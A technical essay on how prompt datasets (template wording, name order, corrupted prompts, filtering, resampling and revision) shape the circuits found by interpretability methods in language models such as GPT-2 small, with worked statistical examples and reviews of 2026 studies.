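The researcher can't run every pair in D, so they estimate μ(e) with the average score in a dataset. A larger dataset brings the estimate closer to μ(e) but doesn't change μ(e) itself, which the researcher sets by choosing D.

Take an invented edge that scores 0.40 on ABBA prompts and 0.10 on BABA prompts. If p is the share of ABBA prompts, then

μ(e) = 0.40p + 0.10(1 − p)

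A researcher who uses equal shares gets a score of 0.25 for this edge, while another who uses 80% ABBA prompts gets 0.34. If both keep edges that score above 0.30, only the second will include this one. They studied the same model, and neither made an error. Even a million more prompts each wouldn't make their scores agree, because they are estimating different quantities.

Most of the eleven choices work this way. The task boundary, the wording, the name order, the words, the limit to single tokens, the corrupted prompt and any filter all change D. The metric changes S. The researcher sets circuit size afterwards, by cutting off the ranked list of edges. Dataset size affects only how close the estimate is to the target. Méloux and colleagues conclude that an edge's importance depends on both the clean and the corrupted prompts, and so isn't a fixed property of the edge.

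This doesn't make the result arbitrary, but an average over ABBA prompts answers a question about ABBA prompts, not about IOI in general.

### Which options are interchangeable?

Trying every option and pooling the results can be as misleading as trying only one. Del Giudice and Gangestad show this in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (2021) with simulated data on inflammation and depression. They set the true effect at 0.20 and then combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers, giving 1,216 analyses. The median estimate was 0.01, because most of the analyses used poor measures or adjusted for the wrong variables.

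Del Giudice and Gangestad propose sorting the options first, into three kinds:

- Equivalent options measure the same thing about equally well, so a researcher can pick any of them or pool them all. In the simulation, three cutoffs for outliers left almost the same number of people in the sample.
- Nonequivalent options either answer different questions or include one that is clearly better. A researcher should use the better one, or report the different questions separately.
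- Uncertain options may or may not be equivalent, or one may be better without anyone knowing which. In the simulation, the right way to treat fatigue depended on whether it was a cause or a result of depression. The researcher should try both and keep the results apart.

Sorting reduced the 1,216 analyses to two sets of six.

Applied to circuits, the sorting has to compare particular options, since one choice can offer options of several kinds. These are typical pairs:

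| Choice | Two options | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Task boundary | Only sentences about giving, or also "said to" | Nonequivalent |
| Template wording | "went to the store" or "were working at the store" | Uncertain |
| Name order | ABBA or BABA | Nonequivalent in GPT-2 small |
| Word lists | One random half of the 100 names or the other | Equivalent |
| Answer length | Only single-token names, or longer ones too | Uncertain |
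| Corrupted prompt | Three new names, or the same two with their roles swapped | Nonequivalent |
| Wrong answers | Keep them or drop them | Depends on how many there are |
| Dataset size | 100 prompts or 1,000 | Nonequivalent (1,000 is more precise) |
| Revision | The old dataset or the new one | Depends on the reason |
| Output metric | Logit difference or accuracy | Nonequivalent |
| Circuit size | The top 4% of edges or the top 5% | Nearly equivalent |

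Template wording is the hardest of these choices to classify, because a circuit study is supposed to find out how the model processes sentences. A researcher can't assume that the model processes "went to the store" and "were working at the store" in the same way, even though an English speaker would treat them as interchangeable when working out who received a drink. But if the researcher calls every rewording uncertain, 15 templates would require 15 separate analyses. The researcher could instead test for equivalence on a small scale. *The Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool for defining multiverse analyses* asks researchers to name a criterion and a threshold for equivalence, and to check it on simulated data or on part of the sample, such as 10%. A circuit researcher could decide to pool two templates if their edge scores correlate above 0.95 on a few dozen prompts. The threshold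 would still be a judgement call, but it would be visible to readers.

How a choice is classified can change with new evidence, as it has for name order. Before 2022, a researcher would have had to classify the choice between ABBA and BABA as uncertain. Swapping the first two names changes the position signal that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, so there is now good reason to report the two orders separately for that model. The choice is still uncertain for any model that nobody has checked.

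The effect of dropping prompts the model gets wrong depends on its error rate. Suppose an edge scores 0.50 on average when the model is right and −0.10 when it is wrong. If the model is right 80% of the time, the edge scores 0.38 on all prompts and 0.50 after filtering, which could easily move it across a cutoff. If the model is right 99.3% of the time, the scores are 0.496 and 0.50, so filtering hardly matters. When errors are common, filtering changes the question from how the model handles these prompts to how it reaches the right answer when it does. Both questions are worth asking, but a circuit found for the second can't explain the model's mistakes.

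The options for the metric are nonequivalent for two reasons. Accuracy is usually the worse choice for scoring edges, because an edge can matter a lot without flipping any answers. Probability and logit difference are both sensitive enough, but they measure different things. In IOI, the logit difference compares only the two names. Wang and colleagues found that the right name gets a probability of just 49% on average, so the logit difference leaves out much of what the model predicts.

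Circuit size is a less troublesome choice than it seems. Going from the top 5% of edges to the top 4% removes a fifth of them, so the two circuits have a Jaccard overlap of 0.8. Circuits of very different sizes are clearly not equivalent, but researchers don't have to choose between them, because a single ranking of the edges gives the circuits of every size.

Whether a revision is legitimate depends on the information that prompted it. Del Giudice and Gangestad allow a researcher to discard a weak measure of inflammation because it hardly correlates with the other measures, but not because it fails to predict depression. By the same reasoning, a circuit researcher may replace a template because it is ambiguous, but not because its circuit had low faithfulness. A template chosen for its faithfulness score may be as defensible as the one it replaced, but the score will still overestimate the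 faithfulness to expect on other templates.

### The best of ten templates

Picking the best of five prompt sets inflated the score by about 0.06 in the earlier example, and the gain grows with more attempts and a wider spread of scores. Suppose a researcher could write any number of equally sensible templates for a task, and the faithfulness of the resulting circuits follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The researcher tries ten templates and publishes the one with the best score. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the published score will average

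0.70 + 1.54 × 0.10 ≈ 0.85

With the same model throughout, a single template would reach the common target of 0.80 16% of the time, while the best of ten templates would reach it 82% of the time.

Someone who rewrites the template after every disappointing run and stops at the first score above 0.80 would need about six attempts on average and would also report about 0.85. The rewriting might feel to them like fixing a faulty dataset. This example does not show whether circuit researchers work this way.

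The gain is smaller if the templates resemble one another, because their scores are then correlated. If the correlation between templates is 0.5, the best of ten scores 0.81 on average.

The score on new prompts depends on why the templates' scores differed. If they differed only because each template had a small, noisy set of prompts, new prompts from the highest-scoring template would average 0.70. If the templates really do differ, new prompts from that template would average 0.85, and a standard test on held-out prompts from it would not expose a problem. On that template, the circuit would be as faithful as reported. But the researcher would have got 0.85 only by picking the template for its score, and a researcher who started with another sensible template should expect 0.70.

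## Does rewording the prompt change the circuit?

How much a researcher can gain by trying ten templates depends on whether the model uses different circuits for them. The usual procedure can't show whether it does, because it averages edge scores over a whole dataset and produces one circuit for all the templates in it. In 2026, two research groups identified a separate circuit for each prompt and compared the circuits. Both found that some template changes produced very different circuits, though which changes did this varied from model to model.

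### One circuit for each prompt

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, a 2023 model of similar size, on three tasks with 1,000 prompts each. The tasks were IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement. In the agreement task, the model should follow "The senators" with a plural verb such as "want".

They scored the edges with their own method, CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching), which refines EAP-IG. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient over the blends of the two prompts. CEAP instead multiplies the change from each blend to the next by the gradient at that point. If a₀, a₁, … are the values of one number in the activation along the way and g₀, g₁, … are the gradients, then

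CEAP score = g₀(a₁ − a₀) + g₁(a₂ − a₁) + …

EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, even when the activation changes much more in some steps than in others, and this can rank edges in the wrong order. In an example from a proof by Wu and colleagues, one edge's activation rises by 1/3, then by 1, then by 1/3, while the gradients are 1, 0 and 1. The edge adds 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0.67 to the output, which is also its CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 1.11, which ranks the edge above another that adds 1.00. CEAP provably avoids this mistake when the output is a sum of separate contributions, but edges in a real model feed into one another, so the proof is only a partial guarantee. Across repeated random samples of the same data, CEAP circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG circuits did, but they weren't consistently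 more faithful.

Wu and colleagues then kept the top edges for each prompt, using a circuit size at which faithfulness differed from 1 by less than 0.2 on average. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups.

But these templates differ in more than their wording. In "The [noun] from the [nouns]", the next verb has to agree with the first noun, while in "The [nouns] that the [noun]" it has to agree with the last. In six of the 15 sentence patterns, the corrupted prompt changes only the last word, as in "The teachers the parent" and "The teachers the parents". Since a transformer reads from left to right, the clean and corrupted runs are identical up to that word, and patching can find only what the model does at the last position. In the other nine patterns, an earlier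 noun changes, and attention heads have to carry the information to the last position. It would be surprising if the circuits for these two kinds of prompt looked alike, and this difference may be what separates the two groups.

A circuit from one template can fail badly on another. Wu and colleagues compared the circuits for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent", which had 712 and 754 edges and an overlap of 0.13. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong form. With only the first prompt's circuit intact, the wrong form's probability was 0.22 higher. The second prompt's circuit did work on the first prompt, where the right form's probability was still 0.26 higher, compared with 0.35 for the full model.

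The results for the other two tasks are harder to interpret. For IOI, Wu and colleagues used seven wordings in both name orders and report that both models use different circuits for different templates. But in GPT-2 small the circuits had 6,000 edges each, almost a fifth of the whole graph, and still missed the faithfulness target. A circuit of that size must include many edges that hardly matter, and two random circuits that large would already have an overlap of 0.10. The greater-than task gives no evidence about wording, because it used just one sentence pattern and its "templates" apparently differ only in a digit of the starting year. Their circuits formed a continuum without clear groups.

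Missing the target may not mean much either, because faithfulness on a single prompt is the circuit's effect divided by the full model's effect, and this ratio becomes very large when the full model's effect is close to zero. If the full model's logit difference changes by 0.01 between the corrupted and the clean prompt and the circuit's changes by 0.21, the faithfulness is 21. On one subject-verb prompt, a circuit of 31 edges came within 0.27 of perfect faithfulness, while a larger circuit for the same prompt missed by about 80. Wu and colleagues regard such extreme scores as mostly harmless, but a few of them can distort an average over 1,000 prompts.

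### Is a complete circuit out of reach?

Wu and colleagues conclude from these results that researchers may be unable to find one circuit that covers a whole task, because different templates activate different circuits and people can express a task in an unlimited number of templates. They write that this "may be challenging" in the abstract of the full paper, but call it "impossible" in the ICML conference's abstract for *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They are mainly worried about steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by intervening on a circuit. If another template uses a different circuit, the intervention may do nothing, or do the opposite of what the researcher wanted.

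Whether the conclusion holds depends on how quickly researchers find new circuits as they add templates, not on the number of templates alone. There are infinitely many English sentences, but many of them can share a circuit, and the subject-verb templates in GPT-2 small fall into two groups. If every new template joined one of those groups, a circuit containing both sets of edges would be complete, and only about twice as large as the circuit for one group.

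Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species they have missed. A standard estimate of the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is the share of animals so far whose species has been seen only once. Suppose 30 templates use only two circuits, each shared by many templates. No circuit appears only once, so the estimated chance that the next template needs a new one is zero. If each of the 30 had its own circuit, the estimate would be 100%, which would justify the pessimism. An estimate of zero doesn't prove that no circuit was missed. A random sample of 30 templates has a 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, chance of missing a circuit that the model uses for 10% of templates. Researchers write their templates by hand, often as variations on one sentence, so the chance of missing a circuit is probably higher.

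A weaker conclusion does hold: a circuit that works on the templates a researcher has tried may fail on others. Wu and colleagues suggest using the similarity of the circuits for different templates as a rough guide to how far to trust an intervention.

Wu and colleagues also tested a possible remedy. Other researchers had trained small models for Python code in which most of the weights are zero, and found that these sparse models have smaller circuits. With so few connections, a model might have to use one circuit for several templates instead of a separate circuit for each. Wu and colleagues checked this on two tasks: closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and predicting what comes after "else" or "elif". They kept about 5% of the edges for each prompt and averaged the overlap between the circuits for prompts from different templates.

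| Model | Quotation marks | "else" or "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Sparse model with similar performance (3.7 million nonzero weights) | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Sparsest model (0.9 million nonzero weights) | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The sparse model that performed most like the ordinary one had no higher overlap between templates on either task. Among the sparse models, this overlap increased as the number of nonzero weights fell, but so did the overlap between circuits for different tasks. The models may have been reusing the same few parts for everything. Wu and colleagues call the overlap between templates low, although random circuits of this size would have an overlap of only about 0.03.

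### Name order in one model, wording in another

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) varied wording and name order separately. They used 15 wordings of the IOI prompt, similar to those of Wang and colleagues, and made 100 prompts for each wording in ABBA order and 100 in BABA order, or 3,000 in total. They then traced a circuit for every prompt that the model completed correctly.

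Their method, ACC++, doesn't use corrupted prompts. It finds out why an attention head looks from one token to another. A head's attention score for the tokens d and s is

score = Σ σₖ (x_d · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s)

Here x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two tokens. The directions uₖ and vₖ, with their strengths σₖ, come from the head's own weights. The score is high when the token doing the looking has a lot of uₖ and the other token has a lot of the matching vₖ, rather like a lock and a key. ACC++ then works as follows:

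1. Start from the components that directly raise the logit of the right answer.
2. For each attention head among them, split the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components, and split each output into the head's directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a possible signal.
3. Remove the strongest signals one by one until the head's attention falls below a threshold. For IOI, the threshold is 2.5 times what the token would get if the head spread its attention evenly.
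4. Add the removed signals to the circuit, and repeat the process for the heads that sent them.

An edge in such a circuit records which component influenced a head and which direction it used. Franco and colleagues computed the overlap between each pair of circuits and grouped the circuits with a standard clustering algorithm.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order into an ABBA group and a BABA group, with no clear subgroups for wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups that followed the wording, with no consistent split by name order. By the ecologists' estimate, a new wording is therefore much more likely to produce a new circuit in Pythia-160M than in GPT-2 small. In Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models, ABBA and BABA prompts tended to separate, but several groups mixed both orders and many wordings.

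Separate groups can still have similar circuits. In Pythia-160M, Franco and colleagues compared a typical circuit for "While Marco and William were working at the store" with one for "While Jack and Lewis were commuting to the station". The two were very similar. One difference was that a head had an additional role at the final "to" in the second prompt, possibly because that prompt contains "to" twice and the model has to distinguish between them.

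In GPT-2 small, ABBA and BABA prompts also differ in the signals that direct the attention of head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9), one of the name mover heads that copy the answer to the output. In both orders, this head attends from the final "to" to the right name. In the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name. Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", so head 9.9 attends to "Kelly". In ABBA prompts the answer is the first name, so a mark for second items would direct attention to the wrong name, and head 9.9 relies instead on more general signals about parallel and repeated structure. When Franco and colleagues added up the signals that head 9.9 receives at "to", the totals for ABBA and BABA pointed in partly opposite directions.

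The descriptions of these signals are tentative, because a language model wrote them from text in which each signal was strong. In a larger automated test, 63% of the descriptions for GPT-2 small fitted text with a strong signal better than random text. The reversal doesn't depend on the descriptions, and it also fits the position signal that Wang and colleagues found in the S-inhibition heads, which include head 8.6.

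In both orders, head 5.9 receives nearly the same signals, and the same five MLP blocks mark the correct name as a proper noun, which helps head 9.9 find it.

### Why did paraphrasing seem harmless?

Méloux and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they paraphrased whole datasets. The circuits overlapped by 0.80 on average, and by 0.89 for IOI in GPT-2 small. The researchers left subject-verb agreement out of this experiment because its prompts were so simple. Including it might have lowered the average, since on that task Wu and colleagues found two groups with almost nothing in common.

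The studies may not disagree about IOI in GPT-2 small. Franco and colleagues found that this model's circuits depend on name order but hardly at all on wording. A paraphrase that keeps the names in place should therefore leave the circuit mostly intact, and an overlap of 0.89 fits this well.

Averaging is another reason for the gap. With exact patching on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half the mean, and with EAP it was often larger than the mean. This variation alone can make two single-prompt circuits differ, but averaging over a dataset removes most of it. If the dataset has several templates, averaging also removes much of the difference between templates.

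Suppose that 60% of the variance in edge scores is the same for every prompt, 10% depends on the template and 30% on the individual prompt. The correlation between two sets of edge scores then depends heavily on what a researcher compares:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two single prompts from different templates | 0.60 |
| Two single prompts from the same template | 0.70 |
| Averages over 100 prompts, one template each | 0.85 |
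| Averages over ten templates with 100 prompts each, no template in common | 0.98 |

All four rows describe the same model with the same sensitivity to templates. The last row is roughly what happens when researchers paraphrase a dataset with many templates, and it would suggest that wording makes no difference.

Random variation between prompts can't fully explain the differences between their circuits, because it would lower the overlap for all pairs of prompts alike. In GPT-2 small, the prompts instead fell into groups by name order or sentence structure. These groups reflect real differences, and averaging over the dataset mixes the groups and hides those differences.

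The circuit also depends on how researchers combine the prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes task circuits that keep only the components found in at least a chosen share of the single-prompt circuits. In an even mix of ABBA and BABA prompts, a component that the model uses for only one order appears in at most half of the circuits, so any threshold above 50% removes it. Averaging scores across the prompts would halve the component's score but keep it in the ranking.

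A fairer test would average within each template and compare the result with the overlap between two random halves of the same data. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on newer and larger models that were grading texts, for example by rating a sentence's grammar from 1 to 5. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, rewording the instruction changed the circuit about as much as switching to the other half of the examples. That change is not negligible, since the circuits from two halves had overlaps of only 0.44 to 0.76 in Qwen2.5-7B, depending on the grading task. Renaming the labels for the parts of the prompt, which a human reader would hardly notice, changed the circuits more.

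### What changes, and in which models

The first five rows of this table are about circuits for single prompts, and the last two about circuits for whole datasets.

| Model | What changed | Effect on the circuits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Name order in IOI | Two clearly separate groups |
| GPT-2 small | Wording in IOI | No clear groups within either name order |
| GPT-2 small | Sentence structure in subject-verb agreement | Two groups with almost no shared edges |
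| Pythia-160M | Wording in IOI | Many small groups, some of them very similar |
| Gemma-2 2B | Name order or wording in IOI | No sharp groups |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B | Wording of a grading instruction | About as large as the effect of new examples |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B | Labels for the parts of a grading prompt | Larger than the effect of new examples |

The clearest effects come from the two smallest and oldest models, and nobody can predict from them which changes will matter in another model. Rai and colleagues tested changes that go beyond rewording. In Llama-3.1-8B, they compared a circuit found on IOI prompts with three people to one found on IOI prompts with filler text, and neither circuit stayed faithful on the other's prompts.

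The answer also depends on how finely researchers describe a circuit. Franco and colleagues compared their IOI circuits at three levels: components, edges, and combinations of an edge and a direction. GPT-2 small has 156 components, 10,296 edges (counting only those into attention heads) and 658,944 combinations. The templates separated more clearly at finer levels. Suppose two circuits contain the same ten edges, but four of the edges use a different direction in each circuit. The overlap is 1 when counting edges and 0.43 when counting combinations, because the circuits share six of the 14 distinct combinations.

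Translating the prompts, a much more drastic change, had a similar effect. Franco and colleagues translated IOI prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced them in mGPT, a multilingual model. Most of the same heads and MLP blocks were active in all four languages, but the signals between them were partly language-specific. The circuits still grouped first by name order and then by language.

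## Does resampling, filtering or revising the dataset change the circuit?

Researchers can change a set of prompts without rewording any of them. They may draw another sample from the same templates, drop the prompts the model gets wrong, or replace part of the dataset after seeing a first result. Direct evidence exists only for resampling, and most of it comes from Méloux and colleagues. Surprisingly, they found that resampling the same prompts changed circuits more than paraphrasing them did.

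### A hundred samples of one dataset

Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits for IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B (a 2024 model with about a billion parameters) and a version of the Llama model tuned to follow instructions. They changed the datasets in three ways and ran EAP-IG again each time:

- For the bootstrap, they drew prompts at random from a dataset, putting each one back before drawing the next. They made 100 new datasets in this way. The circuits had an average overlap of 0.56.
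- They generated fresh datasets with the same procedure as the original. The average overlap was 0.79.
- They paraphrased the prompts, and the average overlap was 0.80.

Circuits can change from sample to sample because an edge's effect differs from prompt to prompt. Exact patching has no measurement error, since it always gives the same score for the same edge and pair of prompts. The wide spread of exact scores in GPT-2 small therefore means that an edge affects the model's output much more on some prompts than on others. EAP scores vary even more because EAP estimates the exact score more accurately for some prompts than for others.

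This variation doesn't have to make a circuit unstable, because an average varies much less than single scores. If the standard deviation of an edge's scores is half their mean, as it often was with exact patching, the average over 100 independent prompts will typically be off by only 5%. But researchers then apply a cut-off, which can turn a small difference in scores into a different circuit.

Suppose a researcher keeps every edge with an average score above 0.100, and one edge has a true average of 0.102. With 100 prompts, its measured average typically differs from the true one by about 0.005, so the researcher keeps the edge in about 65% of samples. Two samples will give different results for this edge 45% of the time, even though its measured averages might be as close as 0.103 and 0.098. The researcher would keep an edge with a true average of 0.200 every time, and with 10,000 prompts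 would nearly always keep the weaker edge too.

A few borderline edges can lower the overlap a lot. If every circuit has 20 edges, of which 12 are always the same and 8 are drawn at random from 16 equally strong candidates, two circuits share on average 16 of their 24 distinct edges, an overlap of about 0.67. The bootstrap result for IOI in GPT-2 small, where the circuit had about 20 edges, was also about 0.67. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a stable core could be hidden in their results, because the Jaccard overlap counts every edge equally.

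### Why would resampling matter more than rewording?

A bootstrapped dataset the same size as the original contains about 63% of the original prompts, some of them more than once, and no new ones. It seems strange that resampling would change a circuit more than generating new prompts or rewriting all the existing ones.

Repeated prompts in the bootstrap samples can't explain the gap. If an edge's scores have variance s², its average over n fresh prompts has variance s²/n. Its average over a bootstrap sample of n prompts varies by almost exactly the same amount around the average for the original dataset. This is why statisticians can use the bootstrap to estimate how much a result would vary in new samples without collecting any. Bootstrapped and fresh datasets of the same size and kind should therefore give about the same overlap.

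The averages also cover different tasks. Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the subject-verb prompts, and their detailed results have no figures for greater-than in GPT-2 small. Five combinations of model and task appear under all three conditions:

| Model and task | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
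| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Over the five shared combinations, the gap between resampling and rewording is even wider, but the difference in circuit error nearly disappears. Méloux and colleagues measured circuit error as the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. Over all tasks, it was 30% for fresh datasets and 15% for paraphrases, but over the shared combinations it was 16% and 15%.

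For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit error was 66% with bootstrapped datasets and 15% with fresh ones. Repeating some prompts and omitting others is very unlikely to have such a large effect, which suggests that the datasets also differed in some other way. The original dataset may have been smaller than the fresh ones or have contained different prompts, but Méloux and colleagues don't give the sizes. If the fresh datasets were four times as large, their average scores would vary half as much. The mix of templates could also matter. If a generator always writes half its prompts in ABBA order, every fresh dataset has the same mix, but the ABBA share in a bootstrap sample of 100 prompts would typically differ from half by about five percentage points.

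These results are evidence that some circuits are too noisy to take seriously, but they are poor evidence that sampling matters more than wording. For IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuits had between 3 and 12 edges, depending on the settings, and most of them disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts. A circuit that disagrees this often is a bad description of the model, even if every sample produces the same circuit.

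Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of their eight combinations of task and model, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small passes. Its overlap is 1.00, but the circuit is a single edge. The next highest overlap is 0.69. The threshold is strict for small circuits, since two seven-edge circuits that share six edges have an overlap of just 0.75. More accurate edge scores might help slightly, as CEAP's did in some of Wu and colleagues' tests.

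The bootstrap has a more basic limitation as a test of prompt choice, because it only resamples prompts the researcher already has. A circuit found on a dataset with one template could easily pass the test and still fail on a different template.

### Changing the strength of the corruption

Méloux and colleagues also varied the corruption by adding random noise to the prompt's token embeddings, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5, instead of writing a different corrupted prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuit changed with the strength of the noise, and the overlaps between circuits were most erratic at about 0.2. They regard each strength as a different question, because different components may carry the effects of small and large disturbances.

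Replacing the second "John" with "Sally" removes one piece of information, while noise doesn't target anything in particular. Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC and two competing methods were very sensitive to the corrupted data, but their clearest example compares corrupted activations with zeros. Neither comparison shows how much a circuit changes when a researcher swaps one sensible corrupted sentence for another when writing prompts by hand.

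### Keeping only the successes

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, GPT-2 small got 79.7% of 300 IOI prompts right, so keeping only those prompts would remove a fifth of the dataset. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which somebody gives "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. Filtering would therefore reduce the share of prompts about keys from 15% to 1%, even though "keys" would still be one of the eight objects on the word list.

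The cause of these failures is unknown. One feature of the model's activity, which seems to represent cryptographic keys, was strongly active on these prompts, but removing it slightly lowered accuracy on them, from 6.7% to 4.4%. The failure rate stayed between 75% and 93% in five random samples of prompts.

The definition of a success can matter even more in other models. Mueller and colleagues scored four models on the same IOI prompts in two ways:

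| Model | Right name is the model's first choice of all tokens | Right name is more probable than the other name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 83% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 71% | 100% |

Filtering by the stricter standard would discard prompts on which the model had identified the indirect object. It would also remove 29% of the prompts for Llama and 1% for Qwen, so a comparison between the two models would use different datasets.

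None of these papers compares a circuit found on all the prompts with one found on the successes alone. The effect on an edge's average score is simple to work out, though. If f is the share of prompts the model gets wrong, then

change in average = f × (average on successes − average on failures)

With 61 failures in 300 prompts, f is about 0.2. If the two averages differ by one standard deviation of the scores, filtering moves the edge's average by 0.2 standard deviations. Dropping 61 prompts at random would typically move it by only 0.03. An edge that works the same way on successes and failures won't change. To find out how many edges do change, a researcher could compare three circuits: one from all the prompts, one from the successes, and one from a random subset of the same size as the successes.

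### Three versions of the IOI dataset

Filtering only removes prompts, whereas a revision can also add them. Researchers rarely document the revisions they make before publication, but several versions of the IOI dataset are public. The table compares the original with the version Conmy and colleagues used to test ACDC and the version Mueller and colleagues built for the MIB benchmark.

| | Original (2022) | ACDC (2023) | MIB (2025) |
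|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 15, each in two name orders | 1 of the original 15 | 43 |
| First names | 100 | Not stated | 166 |
| Prompts for finding the circuit | Just over 200 pairs | 50 | 10,000 |
| Corrupted prompt | Three new names | Three new names | Only the repeated name replaced |

The ACDC version is much narrower than the original. In the example Conmy and colleagues print, John and Mary visit a store and Mary then gives away some milk, so the names are in ABBA order. GPT-2 small uses partly different circuits for ABBA and BABA prompts, so a dataset with only ABBA prompts leaves out half of what the original circuit was meant to explain. The template also seems easier than average. GPT-2 small had a logit difference of 4.11 on it, compared with 3.56 on the original dataset.

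The original circuit did somewhat worse on this version, reaching a logit difference of 3.24, or 79% of the model's, compared with the 87% that Wang and colleagues had reported. But the prompts may not be responsible for the drop, because the ablation methods also differed. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole attention heads with averages, while Conmy and colleagues replaced the activations along single edges with activations from corrupted prompts.

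However, in one run on these 50 prompts, ACDC kept nine attention heads, all of which were among the 26 in the original circuit. With a lower threshold, it also found heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't reported. The strongest parts of the circuit therefore seem to have survived the change of dataset, at least with a template from the original list.

The MIB version is broader but changes the corrupted prompt. With three new names, the clean and corrupted runs differ in which names appear and in whether one repeats, so patching can identify edges that only carry the names. Replacing only the repeated name keeps the first two names and removes most of the difference in which names appear. The two datasets are therefore likely to score some edges differently even when the clean prompts are identical.

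Some revisions are unavoidable because a model can't be expected to handle words it has never seen. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) searched for IOI circuits in small models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and changed the names, places and objects in an existing prompt generator to suit that vocabulary. The new word lists make the circuits harder to compare with earlier ones.

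Researchers often treat the original circuit as the right answer even when the dataset has changed. *CircuitKIT*, a software toolkit, checks six discovery algorithms by comparing the heads they find with the classes of heads in the original circuit. It uses 256 prompts for discovery and one random seed. If an algorithm misses a head in such a test, the result may be an error, or the head may matter less on the new prompts.

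None of these studies runs the same method on two versions of the dataset while holding everything else fixed, so none isolates the effect of revision. None reports the circuit before and after the researchers replaced prompts in response to a first result, either. A shared benchmark limits this kind of revision. Arad and colleagues used the MIB data for a shared task in which contestants had to submit their circuits for testing on private prompts with unseen names and objects, so they could still tune their methods but couldn't change the test prompts.

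### Circuits that survive a few edits

*Certified Circuits* presents a method for small revisions, in which a researcher adds, removes or replaces a limited number of prompts. It works with any discovery algorithm:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset with probability p, and run the algorithm on the prompts that remain.
2. Repeat this many times with different random deletions. The researchers used 1,000 runs.
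3. Keep an edge if it is reliably in the circuit in more than a share τ of the runs, such as 90%. Rule it out if it is reliably absent in more than that share.
4. Abstain on every other edge, which also leaves it out of the final circuit.

The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose someone edits r prompts. In any one run, there is a probability of pʳ that the random deletions remove all r of them, in which case the edits make no difference. The share of runs that include an edge can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. An edge that started above τ keeps its majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5, which gives

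r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p

For IOI in GPT-2 small, p was 0.95 and τ was 0.90, so the formula allows nine edits. These can lower an edge's share by at most 1 − 0.95⁹ = 0.37, from just above 0.90 to just above 0.53. A tenth edit could lower the share to slightly below half.

On the ordinary test prompts, the certified circuit and the standard EAP-IG circuit both reached 100% accuracy, but the certified one used 13% of the model's edges, compared with 30% for the standard one. On a harder version of IOI with distracting clauses, the certified circuit reached 91% accuracy and the standard one 85%, a difference of six prompts in a test set of 100. The researchers tried nine combinations of p and τ for each task and reported the most accurate one, which gave the certified circuits an advantage unrelated to certification.

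*Certified Circuits* proves only that, after the permitted edits, a majority of runs will still give the same decision on each certified edge. This guarantee is weaker than the paper's description of the certified circuit as provably unchanged. Suppose an edge appears in 91% of runs, and after nine edits it appears in 54%. It still has a majority, but if a researcher reran the whole procedure on the edited dataset, the method would abstain on that edge and the circuit would lose it.

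For greater-than, the permitted number of edits was 50, half of the dataset, with the probability p of deleting each prompt at 0.99. This is harder to believe, because with 100 prompts a run keeps one on average, and 37% of the runs (0.99¹⁰⁰) keep none. An edge can't appear in 90% of the runs if more than a third of them have no prompts, unless the software handles empty datasets in some special way.

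A stable circuit can also be wrong. An algorithm that returned the same edges whatever the prompts were would pass certification with any number of edits to the dataset. If EAP-IG overrates an edge on every prompt, certification will keep it. The method also assumes a fixed metric and a fixed way of corrupting prompts.

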